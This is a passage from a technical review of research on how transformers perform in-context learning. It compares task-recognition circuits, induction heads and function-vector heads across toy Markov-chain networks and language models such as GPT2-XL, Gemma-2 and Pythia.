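Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. A model that only recognises a task treats the items and labels in the prompt as two separate collections, and then applies what it already knows:

p(*y* | query, pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)) = p(*y* | query, {*xᵢ*}, {*yᵢ*}).

A few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, regardless of which review has which label. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the example pairs, such as "7" for a good review and "2" for a bad one.

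The semi-context circuit fits this definition of recognition, since it uses the labels without the items they belong to. The full-context circuit is harder to classify, because it doesn't satisfy the equation if it uses the pairing, yet it retrieves only labels it has memorised. Pan and colleagues concede that a model which maps the examples back to something it learned in pretraining might be doing "an advanced form" of task recognition. For the toy network, it is more useful to ask whether the weights already contain the task. By that standard, both circuits that use the context recognise tasks rather than learn them.

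### Two circuits for Markov chains

In most real prompts a model could do either, so it would help to know what makes a network choose. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this in a setting where both strategies work. (Reddy also designed the copying task that Minegishi and colleagues extended.)

The experimenters used Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. They drew *K* chains at random, fixed them, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states. A network can memorise the *K* tables and use the sequence to work out which one applies, or it can count which states have followed the current one so far, which also works on chains it has never seen.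 Each state comes up about 25 times in a full sequence, so the counts are informative.

Early in training, every network simply predicted the states that were common in the sequence. What came next depended on *K*. With many chains, the network abruptly formed an induction head that attends to every position following an earlier occurrence of the current state, and averages what it finds there. With few chains, it formed a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head:

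1. Layer 1 attention joins each state to the one before it.
2. The MLP after layer 1 encodes each pair as a vector, λ(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ).
3. Layer 2 attention averages these vectors over the sequence, which gives a task vector, φ = (1/*n*) Σ λ(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ).
4. The second MLP combines φ with the current state and produces the prediction.

The MLP in step 2 is essential. If λ were just the sum of a term for one state and a term for the other, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred, not on which state followed which.

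To test whether φ determines the task, the researchers ran a network trained on 128 chains on a sequence from chain A and saved the output of layer 2 attention. They then ran the network on a sequence from chain B, replacing the layer 2 attention output with the saved one. The network predicted by applying chain A's transition probabilities to the current state of the B sequence. The researchers also tried to read information out of φ with a linear decoder, and the results indicated that φ represents which chain is likely rather than the transition frequencies.

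### Why 94 chains

The switch between the two circuits was sharp and came at about 94 chains. When the researchers trained 64 networks with exactly 94 chains, varying only the random seed, some formed an induction head early and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of two circuits,

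π = θ π_a + (1 − θ) π_b.

Training raises θ whenever circuit *a* predicts better. The gradient that improves circuit *a* is multiplied by θ, and the gradient that improves circuit *b* by 1 − θ, so the circuit that is ahead also learns faster. If θ adjusts quickly, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even when the other circuit would have been better in the end. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while an induction head takes about the same time to learn however many there are.

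Two interventions support this. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention in layer 1, which the induction head needs, roughly doubled the threshold. Feeding the correct chain's identity to the second MLP, which makes memorising easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first result is particularly convincing because the intervention changed only the speed of learning, not the network's capacity.

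With more than 94 chains, the induction head formed first but memorisation eventually replaced it, and this took longer as *K* increased. Extrapolating the delay suggests that beyond about 7,000 chains, memorisation would never replace the induction head. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, puts this limit at about 5,000. In a simplified model of the circuit, the limit depended heavily on the final MLP, and removing one of its hidden layers cut the limit by a factor of ten.

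Neither number applies to the task-inference setting, where an induction head usually has nothing to match, so there is no race. This may be why adding tasks, up to 18, only slowed the network's learning.

### How close is the full-context circuit?

The task recognition head looks a lot like the full-context circuit:

| | Induction head | Task recognition head | Full-context circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
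| Layer 1 attention | Joins each state to the previous one | Joins each state to the previous one | Joins each label to its item |
| MLP between the layers | Not needed | Encodes each pair | None in the main network |
| Layer 2 attention | Selects states that followed the current one | Spreads over the whole sequence | Goes to the labels |
| Final step | Outputs the average of what it found | Decodes the average with the current state | Decodes the result with the query |

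The resemblance is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither paper demonstrates it. There is a theoretical reason to expect it, though. The order of the examples in a prompt carries no information about the task, so a network loses nothing by averaging over them, provided it encodes each example well enough first. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analysed a transformer built in exactly this way, with a prediction of the form

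ρ( (1/*k*) Σ φ(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), query ).

For regression problems, they proved that such a network can approach the best possible predictor, and that uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially with the number of examples.

The missing MLP is the main problem with the comparison, because the main network can't encode a pair in the way step 2 requires without it. The standard transformer that Minegishi and colleagues also trained has an MLP in the right place, so it is a better place to look for a true task recognition head. Gibson and colleagues' substitution experiment would be easy to repeat on it. This would involve taking the layer 2 attention output at the query from a task 1 prompt, inserting it into a task 2 prompt with a different query, and checking whether the network gives the new query its task 1 label.

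### Shuffled labels

Minegishi and colleagues connect their circuits to language models in three ways. One connection is to a puzzling result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels in language models' prompts with random ones, and accuracy fell by only 0–5 percentage points in nearly all the models. If models learned the task from the examples, random labels should have lowered accuracy much more.

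Minegishi and colleagues suggest that language models contain something like the semi-context circuit. To support this, they shuffled the labels among the examples in each prompt and found that their own network's accuracy rose in phase 2 of training. That rise was almost guaranteed, because a circuit that uses only the set of labels is unaffected by their order. The paper does not discuss the results in phase 3, which would be more informative.

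Even a phase 3 result would be hard to interpret with this kind of shuffle. Of the 24 ways to arrange four labels, 15 leave at least one label with its original item, and one correct pair is often enough to identify the task. By a rough calculation, a network that relied only on the pairs and picked the task that fitted most of them would still be right about 70% of the time, and a label-only network about 75%. Using only the nine arrangements that move every label would separate the possibilities much better. The pair-based network should drop to about 36%, the label-only network should stay near 75%, and a network that compares all the items with all the labels, regardless of pairing, should stay near 100%.

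Shuffling also changes the labels less than the method used by Min and colleagues, who drew new labels at random from those the task allows and so changed how often each label appears. Label frequency probably produces the 75% plateau. If so, drawing evenly from the labels a task uses would give the toy network an accuracy of about 54%, because its only remaining clue would be which labels are absent from the other tasks. Drawing the labels in their true proportions would keep accuracy at about 75%. Min and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy when they drew labels from the true distribution, which mildly supports the proposed connection. But language tasks often have their own labels, which makes them much easier to recognise than tasks that share the same 32 labels.

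Later work shows that the puzzle depends on the model. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. As models grew and were given more examples, accuracy with random labels stayed about the same while accuracy with correct labels rose, so the gap between them widened. Min and colleagues had mostly used models of up to 13 billion parameters with 16 examples, where the gap is small.

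Pan and colleagues also replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers and changed the mapping for every prompt. Small models did badly, but the largest GPT-3 and OPT models, given 16 examples, were as accurate as they were with ordinary labels. Neither the semi-context circuit nor the full-context circuit can explain this, because the weights could not have stored the mapping in advance. The right label does appear in the prompt, however, so a circuit that copies from similar examples could in principle produce it.

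### From GPT2-XL to causal tests

For a more direct comparison, Minegishi and colleagues examined GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers. Each prompt contained two examples and a query, drawn from the 872 labelled film-review snippets in the SST2 dataset. The attention patterns appeared in the same order as in the full-context circuit. In the early layers, the labels attended relatively strongly to the text of their reviews. In the middle and later layers, the end of the prompt attended more to the labels.

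This is weak evidence that the circuit exists in language models. The measurements average over every head in a layer, so they can't show whether any particular heads work together. Labels might attend to the review before them only because it is nearby, and the researchers didn't compare them with other words in the same position. Nor did they block any of this attention to see whether the answers changed. Because they tested GPT2-XL only after it had finished training, the results can't show whether its circuits appeared in phases.

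In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) ran a causal test on Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Their five tasks included naming capitals and putting verbs into the past tense. They credit earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, with the idea that each example's label collects information about the task and that later attention heads combine it.

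The researchers cut the flow of information from one position to another by replacing what the second would read from the first with the equivalent from a prompt made of random words. They first kept only the connections from each item to its label, from the labels to the end of the prompt, and from the query to the end of the prompt, which together are nearly the full-context circuit. This preserved at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the tasks involving capital cities and capitalising words.

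The circuits had lacked connections between examples. When the researchers restored some of these, from one item to the next or from one label to the next depending on the task, the circuits recovered at least 90% of the full accuracy with ten examples. The restored connections mostly carried information about type, such as that the items are countries.

Communication between examples mattered even more when some examples were ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is also "put", so "put, put" could just as well come from a copying task. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model was still right 95% of the time, while the accuracy of the circuit without communication between examples fell from 93% on ordinary verbs to 56%. Further tests showed that the representations of the unambiguous examples changed when ambiguous ones were present, which allowed them to outweigh the misleading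 signal. The full-context circuit has no equivalent stage, since each label reads only its own item before the query reads the labels.

Two other results fit the toy model better. Bakalova and colleagues took the information that determines where the end of the prompt attends and replaced it with the equivalent from other valid prompts for the same task. Accuracy barely changed, so the models were not picking out the examples most similar to the query, as an induction head would. They also scrambled the pairs, so that France went with London, while keeping countries as items and cities as labels. The circuit failed in four of the five tasks, so it used the pairing in those. When matching athletes to sports, it kept over 90% of its accuracy, so the same model largely ignored the pairing in that task.

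### Task vectors and the heads that carry them

Minegishi and colleagues present their circuits as a step towards explaining how a model computes the task vector that Hendel and colleagues found, but they don't extract a task vector from their own network or swap one between prompts. Finding a task vector also wouldn't show that a model had only recognised a stored task. When Gibson and colleagues trained their stripped-down circuit on enough chains, with a vector large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities, the circuit made good predictions on new chains too.

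In language models, researchers have traced such vectors to particular attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt looked for these heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each head, they took its average output on correctly labelled prompts for a task, inserted it into prompts with shuffled labels, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest effect are called function-vector heads.

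Function-vector heads and induction heads tend to score fairly highly on each other's measures, which can make induction heads look more important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

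Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, reached an apparently different conclusion in Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models with up to 34 billion parameters. They searched for heads that push the output towards the set of possible labels, and for heads that favour the right label over the others. Removing the top 3% of the label-set heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of the right-label heads left most answers valid but lowered accuracy by about 30%. The label-set heads attended more to the labels in the prompt and overlapped considerably with induction heads.

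The disagreement probably comes more from the tasks tested than from the models. Yang and colleagues mainly used classification, where the prompt already contains the possible answers and copying helps narrow them down. Yin and Steinhardt tested on queries whose answers were not in the prompt, as in the task-inference setting. Yang and colleagues also use "recognition" in a weaker sense, since a model can narrow the answer to "positive" or "negative" without identifying which task distinguishes them.

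Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training, using copies the developers had released. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They find this harder to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

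The toy network develops in a different order. Its full-context circuit follows two circuits that don't copy, rather than an induction head. This is unsurprising, because copying would hardly have improved its predictions, whereas ordinary text is full of repetition. The only clear similarity is that heads change function during training in both the toy network and language models, but the toy network has a single head per layer, so any new circuit had to reuse the same heads.

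Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing the stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which weakening copying during training barely affected task inference. Their result counts against a strong version of the idea, although induction heads may still help function-vector heads form when both are present.
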